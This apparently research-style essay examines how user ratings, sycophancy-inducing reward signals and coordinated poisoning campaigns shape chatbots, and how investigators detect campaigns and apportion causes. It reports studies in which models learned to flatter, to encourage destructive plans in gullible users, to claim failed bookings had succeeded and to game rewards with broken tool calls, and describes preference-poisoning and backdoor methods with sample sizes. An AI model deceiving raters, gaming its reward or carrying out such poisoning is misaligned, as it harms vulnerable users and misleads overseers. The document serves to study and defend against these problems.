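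In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings from real users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated classifiers to look for conversations that might leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. In some, Claude went well beyond flattery, for instance by confirming people's stories of persecution or writing whole romantic messages for them to send. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher rate of thumbs up than the baseline.

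That is a correlation among people who chose to give feedback, and the classifiers make mistakes. The researchers also suggest that some users may want to hand decisions over. Still, it is evidence from a working product that users can rate worse responses more highly when the stakes are high. Waiting for users to change their minds won't repair the data either. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude said they regretted it, but most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged went on believing them.

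### How training enlarges a small preference

A modest preference in the ratings can produce a large change in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how strongly the training favours high rewards.

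In the business plan example, suppose the model gives the flattering answer one time in five before training. With all three signals in the formula, that answer's reward is higher by 0.029. Training raises its frequency from 20 to 25 per cent if *β* is 10, and to 52 per cent if *β* is 50. With only the thumbs signal added, the honest answer's reward is higher by 0.115, and training at a *β* of 50 cuts flattery to less than one answer in a thousand. Changing the weights by a few points can therefore make the difference between the same training procedure nearly eliminating flattery and making it the more common answer.

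Sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. When the rewards come from people's choices between pairs of answers, the pairs that matter are those in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. The standard method weights each pair by the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, so the reward can favour correction even when most choices favour agreement. For example, 60 per cent of raters might choose agreement in nine of ten equally common pairs, while only 1 per cent do in the tenth because the agreeing answer is appalling. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average reward favours correction because the near-unanimous rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

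Real reward models favour agreement on some questions and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. Training on preferences therefore does not always produce sycophancy, and a developer can check its own reward model for a bias towards agreement before using it.

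Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training on users' thumbs ratings will produce more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent annotators. Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, but users judge answers to their own, so a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The conjecture has not been tested in their work, and their theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

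### What a model can learn from gullible users

Flattery is a fairly mild result of training on approval. Williams and colleagues built their loop of simulated users and repeated retraining to look for worse results. They use the term "feedback gaming" for cases where a model learns to win good ratings in ways that harm or deceive the rater. Their 2024 experiment, the founding study of this problem in chatbots trained on user feedback, had four settings.

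In the first setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the second, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. In the last, users asked political questions and liked answers that matched their own opinions.

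The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. At first, it almost always behaved acceptably. Within a few rounds of retraining, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

Users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward it for such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reran that setting with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users now rated sensibly, except for a minority whom the background text portrayed as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their destructive plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. The researchers also found this effect without telling the model outright that these users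 were gullible. The sound ratings of the other 98 per cent did not protect the vulnerable users, because the model could satisfy both groups by treating them differently.

The obvious remedies did poorly. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, but even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did not reduce harmful behaviour by much. The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they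 really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter missed much of this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the harm too, because the harmful models scored about the same as the original. When only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the scores did not differ. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful. A developer relying on such benchmarks could truthfully report that its model had passed, which is a reason to ask what a test covered before accepting it as evidence that the developer took care.

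It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial chatbots. The models were small, with 8 billion weights in the main experiments and at most 27 billion in a check on another family, Gemma-2. Language models played the users, so no real person rated anything, and the researchers concede that the setting with harmful choices was unrealistic. Apart from the safety examples, they trained the models on ratings alone. The experiment therefore shows what can happen without anything like the primary signal that OpenAI says normally held sycophancy in check.

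Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small fraction of real users to reward harmful answers. The thumbs data from Claude suggest that such users exist, but it is harder to say whether there are enough of them. In the simulation, the effect showed little sign of fading as Williams and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable users to 2 per cent, the smallest they tried. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, a sixth of that share, and a vulnerable person does not necessarily give misleading ratings. Nobody has shown that the effect would persist at that level with real people.

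### Products that learn from live use

Reports from products in use suggest that models do learn to exploit what users' reactions fail to measure, though the known cases are far less sinister than the simulated ones. Some of the clearest cases come from Cursor, which makes a code editor that includes AI models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its programming model Composer into rewards, retrains the model, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The reactions include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.

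Composer works partly through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. At first Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a lower reward by making a broken call, and it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with broken calls as bad ones. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it made edits, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

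In both cases, users reacted reasonably to the work in front of them. The error was in Cursor's rules for converting their reactions into rewards, so an investigator who examined only the feedback would not have found it.

Feedback from use can also have the effect developers hope for. In an A/B test, users kept slightly more of the edits made by a retrained Composer and sent about 3 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, which suggests code as people type, in a similar way. The new version of Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. A model could achieve that partly by offering only the safest suggestions, which may well be what people want when they are trying to concentrate.

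*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict these ratings gave higher scores to flattery. It also scored long answers above useful clarifying questions, since people tend to wait for the final answer before they rate. The team therefore decided not to use such predictors as a direct target in reinforcement learning, but kept them as one of several scores for choosing which answers to train on.

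They had also had a problem with their twelfth version. A reward model trained on user conversations rated it better than its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but when real people used it, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, had rated the older version higher. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or an unusually high score on either, as a warning. This protects against versions that reward models score highly but people don't like. It would not have caught HH, because people in the A/B test did like it.

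Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a safeguard that simulations lack, because real users trying to get something done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is plausible for programming, where people often discover quickly that the code doesn't work. Someone who is told that his bad business plan is brilliant may not find out otherwise for a year. ChatGPT's users caught HH within a weekend because its praise was absurd. The subtler flattery in the version that replaced it was harder to catch, and by the Times's account ChatGPT kept telling some people what they wanted to hear through the summer, until OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August.

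## Recognising a coordinated campaign

Members of a coordinated campaign share a plan, so an investigator has to find evidence of that plan. A large number of harmful ratings is not enough. The users whose ratings made ChatGPT more flattering had no plan to do so. They liked the same kind of answer, and thousands of similar ratings can look coordinated in a log file. The developer may also prefer to believe there was a campaign, since an attack by outsiders is less embarrassing than a bad training decision.

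### Known campaigns against systems that learn from users

Spam filters learned from their users long before chatbots did. If enough people mark a message as "not spam", the filter starts letting similar messages through. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of these votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers were using hijacked email accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably hijacked for this purpose.

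In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He also described a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star reviews in 2017 to lower the CNN app's ranking.

The known campaigns against AI answers have mostly worked through public posts. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reported that misinformation groups had once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One Reddit community devoted to the subject, r/poison, had 46,000 followers. Some campaigns are commercial. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that peptide sellers had spammed a forum for "biohackers" to influence both services'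 answers.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a group changing a major commercial chatbot by rating its answers. One may have gone unreported, because developers publish little about what they find in their ratings. Developers can link coordinated accounts, though. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tied more than 15,000 accounts to a single effort to copy the model's abilities rather than corrupt it.

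### Signs of a campaign, and their innocent explanations

Suppose the investigator of the April update finds a burst of thumbs up on replies that discouraged people from taking blood pressure tablets. The forum members may have produced it, but so might thousands of worried viewers who went to the chatbot on the same evening after a television programme about side effects.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A check that helps |
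|---|---|---|
| The ratings arrive close together | News or a viral post prompted the same question; people in one time zone are awake at the same hours | Compare them with other users' ratings on the subject that day |
| Many of the accounts are new | A launch or free offer brought in new users | Compare the share of new accounts among all raters that week, and see what else these accounts do |
| The prompts are nearly identical | People copied a prompt from an article, a class exercise or a button in the app | Find where the wording came from, and whether its author also asked for a particular rating |
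| The accounts agree on one topic only | They share an experience or a belief | See whether they approve of plainly false answers too, provided these serve the supposed aim |
| Someone publicly called for action | Readers ignored the call, or boasted of things they never did | Match accounts and dates to the call, and see whether their ratings changed after it |

General hostility is missing from the table because it is so common. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed about 30 per cent of the participants as adversarial or toxic. People who insult a chatbot for fun may still rate its replies fairly. In the study's hostile conversations, independent judges approved of 81 per cent of the replies that users had liked, compared with 77 per cent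 of the replies that nobody had rated.

Agreement on a single topic is more suspicious, since a careful saboteur has good reason to behave normally on other topics. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) simulated people labelling messages as safe or unsafe to train a classifier, and made half of them trolls. Trolls who lied about every message raised the classifier's error rate from 4 to 31 per cent, and trolls who lied only about unsafe messages raised it to 21 per cent. But normal ratings also differ by topic. *CharacterFlywheel* found that the balance of thumbs up to thumbs down varied significantly between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. An odd-looking balance on medical questions therefore has to be compared with the usual balance for those questions.

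A public call to act is the most direct evidence of a plan, but it is weak evidence that anyone carried it out. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6 per cent) involved data poisoning, mostly by feeding false text to the programs that collect web pages for training. In the anti-AI communities, most posts about tools for doing this only discussed them, while 31 per cent urged people to use them. The search relied largely on the names of known tools and missed most posts about actions that didn't mention one. People can give dishonest ratings without a tool, so the study does not show how often others call for that.

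Some calls for sabotage lead to action. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training, contained 564 documents produced by sabotage tools. The equivalent evidence for ratings would be a forum post that asks members to reward certain answers, followed by a change in how those members' accounts rate. If the accounts had already been rating that way for months, the post did not cause the pattern.

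### How much timing can prove

Investigators often look for accounts that act at nearly the same moment. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined how reliable this sign is, using 26 known influence operations on social media. For each pair of accounts that had acted on the same item, such as a post or a hashtag, they measured the average gap between the two accounts' actions. They then randomised the timing of the actions 100 times and counted how often the resulting gap was as short as the real one.

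Whether accounts look coordinated depends on what the random version of their activity preserves. If it spreads each account's actions evenly over the period when the account was active, two strangers who both go online after dinner look coordinated. Preserving each account's usual hours fixes that, but two strangers who reacted to the same viral post still look coordinated. Preserving the surge of interest in each post fixes that too, but can also hide real coordination. The researchers tested seven kinds of action separately within each operation, and with this last version about half of the tests found no measurable coordination among the operation's known accounts. Even so, by their calculations, 18 of the 26 operations should have been detectable when all the kinds of action were combined.

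Iannucci and colleagues also found unusually tight clusters in almost every test, whether or not those clusters were the operation. When they combined the seven kinds of action, typically only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts they picked out belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. The rest were mostly ordinary accounts included for comparison. A diagram of tightly linked accounts in a company's incident report is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a campaign.

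Small campaigns may be impossible to detect from the timing of their ratings. In the analysis, each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that their timing would arise by chance. The score averages zero for independent accounts. For the practical tests analysed to detect a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, the average score within the group has to exceed roughly √*n*/(*k* − 1). That is about 0.8 for 400 accounts among 100,000, and about 8 for 40 accounts. The known operations averaged between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on how chance was defined. So a campaign of 400 accounts might well be detectable, but the few dozen members of the forum probably would not be.

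In theory, combining four independent, equally strong signs halves the average score needed to recognise a campaign. The gain was smaller with the real operations, partly because different members took part in different activities.

### The cost of a false accusation

Even a very accurate detector flags many innocent people when campaigns are rare. The method in *Spam or ham?* had a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. If 10 million people rate a chatbot's answers and 500 of them belong to a campaign, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 17,000 people. Even if it caught all 500 campaign members, they would make up fewer than three in every hundred flagged accounts. That may be good enough for deciding which ratings to examine more closely, but not for naming anyone as a participant.

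A correct match can also lead investigators to the wrong person. The owners of the hijacked email accounts had not voted for anything. Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever gains from fake feedback arranged it, because his team had seen countless cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished. If the April ratings favoured a company selling herbal remedies, that would be a reason to investigate the company, but it would not prove that the company arranged them.

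People may also coordinate openly and for good reasons. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties, since activists can be both organised and genuine, and one person with a fake account can deceive people alone. Most of the coordinated groups detected in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) were engaged in advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian organising, so treating coordination as a sign of harm would have misclassified them.

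A patients' association might ask its members to give a thumbs down whenever the chatbot dismisses a recognised side effect. This would be a coordinated campaign but not poisoning, because the members want the model to be more accurate. If the developer mistook them for the hostile forum, it would discard some of its most useful medical feedback and publicly blame sick people for its own mistake. It might also leave the reward formula unchanged, and the next version of the model would then flatter people just as much.

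### What a campaign could achieve with ratings alone

Most early research on poisoned preferences gave the attacker more power than a chatbot user has. According to Hillel and colleagues, the attacker typically controlled both the question and the answer in the training data. Attackers usually aimed to change a model's style or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2023, for example, Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the human preferences used to train a reward model.

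*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and click thumbs up or down. The model itself has to produce the text that training will reinforce, so the attacker writes a prompt that sometimes elicits the truth and sometimes the desired falsehood, then rewards the falsehood. The attack works best when the two are about equally likely, because the model has to produce the falsehood before anyone can reward it, but has little to learn if it already produces it every time.

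The researchers tested two open models with about 7 billion weights each, and report their main results for one, Zephyr-7B-beta. In the standard experiment, they trained it on 2,000 rated examples, of which 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the method for single ratings that Williams and colleagues also used. Then they asked the model new questions without the manipulative wording.

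One aim was to make the model treat a made-up animal as real. Before training, it chose the false statement about the animal over the true one 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 51 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent if the attacker had also included the target question in the poisoned prompts. In the same kind of test, the rate at which it chose false financial news rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed.

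A model's choice between two statements is much easier to influence than the answers it writes. When the researchers asked open questions, the invented animal and the false news rarely appeared, even in runs where 40 per cent of the data was poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16 per cent of open answers. By contrast, after the standard 200 poisoned examples, 60 per cent of the model's open answers to the relevant programming requests contained the security flaw. The researchers' explanation is that the model already knew how to write insecure code and only had to come to prefer it, whereas the animal was new and contradicted what the model had learned.

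In the case of the tablets, a model trained on internet text can already tell people to trust their bodies, so a campaign to make it do that more often is closer to the insecure code than to the imaginary animal. This comparison is only a guess, because nobody has tested medical advice of this kind.

The attack was also much weaker with a different training method. Under Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report 11 per cent for the multiple-choice test and 5 per cent for open answers. They call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, which overstates the similarity, but the result does support their narrower claim that the vulnerability is not confined to one method.

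It is unclear how far these results apply to a large commercial chatbot. The researchers gave their manipulative prompts to GPT-5 and got the false answer 43 per cent of the time, so a much stronger model also produces false answers that an attacker could rate highly. They did not train GPT-5 on the results, and there appears to be no published replication of the ratings-only attack on a model of that size. The small models they did train also learned from every rating, without the filters or competing reward signals a company might use.

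In related experiments, attackers who controlled part of the preference data had mixed success. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 per cent of the preference pairs were poisoned to make models disparage AI whenever the subject came up. After training, the two models ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one about 99 per cent of the time, but the attack succeeded in only 30 per cent of one model's answers and 7 per cent of the other's, so here too, learning which answer to prefer did not reliably lead them to write it. By contrast, *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports about 80 per cent success on one task with 8 per cent poisoned data, in a 2-billion-weight model that handles images and text.

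### Why honest ratings may not dilute the poison

A few hundred dishonest ratings may influence a model even among millions of honest ones. In the false news experiment, with about 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

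Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones are mostly about something else. Ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and cover letters contain no information about a company's share price, so they cannot offset a hundred false ones on that subject. If this is right, honest ratings protect a model mainly when they concern the same question as the false ones. A campaign on an obscure subject might therefore meet less resistance than one on a popular subject, or none at all.

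The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training text designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-weight models.

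Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In tests on a Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. But none of these attacks used ratings, and a secret trigger especially favours the attacker, because ordinary data never contains it and so has no examples that counter the poisoned ones. They also found that further training on clean text could slowly weaken a backdoor, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial model goes through.

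Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users or by nobody in particular, it answered 72 per cent of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. Their explanation is that training doesn't push the model to connect Michael's name with anything when every example mentions him, and that the clean examples supply the missing contrast. They did not study user ratings, but their result suggests that a developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch of data alone, see no effect, and wrongly declare the batch harmless.

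Some evidence suggests that corrupting a model through false feedback can be difficult. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, who concluded that an attacker adding false preferences to a dataset may need a great many of them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that dishonest raters cannot influence the reward if fixed rules decide it, for instance by checking whether an answer is correct. That works for arithmetic, but it is harder to write such a rule for a kind and sensible reply to a man who is tired of taking his medication.

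In the invented case, forty forum members giving five ratings each would supply 200 poisoned examples, as many as the standard experiment used. With so few accounts, only the members' own posts or a close reading of what they rewarded would expose them. Nobody outside the large developers has been able to test whether 200 ratings would noticeably affect a model that also learns from millions of others.

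## Measuring how much each cause contributed

The developer of the April chatbot could measure the effect of the forum's ratings by repeating the training without them and counting how often the new model praises people for stopping their tablets. Researchers use this kind of retraining to check cheaper ways of measuring how much each cause contributed. But retraining is expensive, and even a perfect result would not show how to divide an effect among causes that worked together.

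### Retraining with something left out

To retrain without one group's data, the developer needs the original training data, a record of who supplied each item, the starting weights and the training code. Removing any data changes a model slightly, so if the forum gave 200 ratings, the developer should also retrain without 200 other ratings picked at random and compare the results. It should repeat both retrainings several times because training is partly random.

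Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gave a small language model extra reward for answering one made-up word with another. Retraining without the rewarded answers made this habit 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. In a closely related experiment, three runs with identical settings produced models that showed the habit in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of tests. A developer that trained each version only once could easily mistake such variation for the effect of the forum.

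Retraining also covers only one round of a longer process. If the forum had been rating answers since January, its ratings might have changed the March model, whose answers ordinary users then rated. Without the forum, those users would have seen different answers, which nobody has rated.

An investigator can measure the effect of a group's ratings by removing them from the data. To measure the effect of the developer's decision to use a reward signal, the investigator can keep all the data and set that signal's weight to zero, as Meta's researchers did with predicted heart reactions.

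Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used one grading system to study three suspected causes of sycophancy, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user needed correcting. They began with three public datasets of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the margin was often largest where the user was right. There were exceptions. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the margin reached 23.4 points for mistaken moral or personal claims.

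They then trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. Instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. Finally, they gave 14 existing models a short profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

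The two figures don't show that memory causes more than twice as much sycophancy as badly written instructions, because they come from different models and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to make the judge reward sycophancy. The researchers also did not train any model on the human preferences or combine the three causes in one system. Their results make each cause plausible, but a developer would have to run such tests on its own model to learn what happened there.

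### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large model without the feedback from each suspicious group of users in turn would cost too much, so researchers try to predict the result. An influence function measures how much some behaviour *f* would change if training gave one example slightly more or less weight. If the example's weight is *w*, normally 1, the estimated effect of removing it is −∂*f*/∂*w*. To estimate the effect of removing a group, researchers add up the estimates for all its examples.

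For large neural networks, this derivative is hard to calculate, and most methods only approximate it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated it exactly by working backwards through the steps of training. To test their predictions, they removed random samples of 1 per cent of the data and retrained the model. For a language model with 2 billion weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, whereas earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse when they removed as much as 20 per cent. Their method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every answer investigated.

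The method also predicts what one particular model would have done if the data had been different but every random choice in training had stayed the same. Earlier methods predict an average over many possible training runs. After an incident, the particular model usually matters more, since it was the one that answered the man with the tablets. But any estimate that adds up separate effects will miss harm that two groups of ratings cause only in combination.

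Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied human preferences with an approximation that needs less computation. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and switched the labels on about 4 per cent so that the more sycophantic answer counted as the better one. They then trained a reward model on all the pairs and tried to find the altered ones. Given one altered and one unaltered pair at random, their method ranked the altered pair as more suspicious 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method also needed a small, carefully chosen set of examples in which the better answer was helpful without being sycophantic.

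The method was then used on the original labels to look for a bias towards long answers. Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random. The method is therefore accurate enough to decide which ratings a person should reread, but it would be unfair to accuse a rater on this evidence alone, because 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were correct. The method also measures only how ratings affect the reward model, and the chatbot's later training may weaken or strengthen that effect.

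Other methods use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* tested one on OLMo 2, an open model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference tuning. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between the new harmful answers and its earlier refusals. They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. When they removed the 30,000 closest matches from the set of 378,000 pairs and retrained the model, harmful answers fell by 63 per cent.

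Once the researchers had built the probe, ranking all the pairs with it cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. These figures exclude retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise reports that simple probes performed about as well as influence functions and were more than ten times faster.

Tracing behaviour learned through reinforcement learning seems harder. Nautiyal tried several standard methods on the model with the made-up words, and they identified the training steps responsible more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, also beat chance by more than a factor of four. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning something. Attempts to identify the individual answers responsible gave different results from run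 to run.

### When no group of examples stands out

Sometimes no small set of training examples is to blame. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3, a later open model, gave a correct answer and then abandoned it when the user objected. Preference tuning raised that rate from 12 to 32 per cent, although the study found no examples of such behaviour in the data.

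Much of the data consisted of pairs in which a large model's answer counted as better than a small model's. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6 per cent, so the labels mattered. But sycophancy hardly changed when the researchers used Goodfire's method to remove the 60,000 most suspicious pairs. A random 75,000 pairs, less than 30 per cent of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect.

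A company with data like this could truthfully report that removing any one contributor's examples made no difference. The dataset as a whole could still have made the model worse, and the people who decided how to label it could still be partly to blame.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee describe a similar problem with ordinary training examples. They tried to stop a model from telling people that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained such wording, but removing the 10 per cent that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10 per cent at random. The same was true of most of the behaviours they tried to remove. Many appeared even when they trained the model only on programming problems, so they suspect that the model had learned them earlier and that almost any training as an assistant brings them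 out.

They had more success when they added the cause to the training data themselves. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations misbehaved in about 19 per cent of its answers. An AI judge found 97 per cent of the bad examples, and retraining without the 6,000 examples it picked eliminated the misbehaviour. When they instead removed the 6,000 examples with the highest influence estimates, the model still misbehaved in 12 per cent of its answers, hardly better than the 14 per cent after random removal. The forum's ratings might be as easy to find as the financial advice, because they concern one subject. The influence of thousands of people who liked warm answers is probably harder to trace, like the sycophancy in OLMo 3.

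### Causes that combine

Separate tests like OpenAI's can mislead badly. In an invented example, a developer wants to start using ratings, memory and fresh data. Ratings alone raise the rate of sycophantic answers by 4 percentage points, while memory and fresh data alone raise it by 1 point each. Ratings and memory together raise it by 12 points, ratings and fresh data by 10, and memory and fresh data by 3. All three together raise it by 24 points.

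If the developer adds one change at a time to the old model, the effects total 6 points, which leaves three quarters of the increase unexplained. If it instead removes one change at a time from the finished model, the rate falls by 21 points without ratings, 14 without memory and 12 without fresh data. Those effects total 47 points, almost twice the actual increase. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) describes the same difficulty with smoking and asbestos. A patient might have stayed healthy if just one of the two had been absent, so the shares of disease attributed to each can add up to well over 100 per cent.

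The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Imagine adding the causes one after another and noting how much each raises the total when its turn comes. A cause's Shapley value is its average added effect over all possible orders. With three changes there are six orders:

| Order of adding | Ratings | Memory | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, memory, fresh data | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Ratings, fresh data, memory | 4 | 14 | 6 |
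| Memory, ratings, fresh data | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Memory, fresh data, ratings | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Fresh data, ratings, memory | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Fresh data, memory, ratings | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **11.7** | **6.7** | **5.7** |

In the first row, ratings add 4 points, memory adds 8 to bring the total to 12, and fresh data adds the remaining 12. Every row adds up to 24, so the exact averages do too. Memory accounts for more than a quarter of the increase, even though it looked almost harmless by itself, because it makes the other changes worse.

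The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally meant to divide a profit fairly among people who had earned it together. The shares add up to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and two causes with the same effect in every combination get the same share. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proves that no other formula meets these three conditions and a fourth, about adding separate problems together.

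The calculation needs a measurement for every combination of changes. Three changes require eight versions of the model, including the one with no changes, and ten require 1,024. A developer with many changes could test a random selection of the orders in which to add them and accept a rougher answer.

### More causes than needed

There can also be more causes than the outcome requires. Suppose 100 bad ratings are enough to make the chatbot discourage people from taking their tablets, and thirty forum members give ten each. Removing any one member's ratings would still leave 290, so each member could say that the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway.

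*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1+*k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause became decisive. In the paper's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner is already decisive and scores 1.

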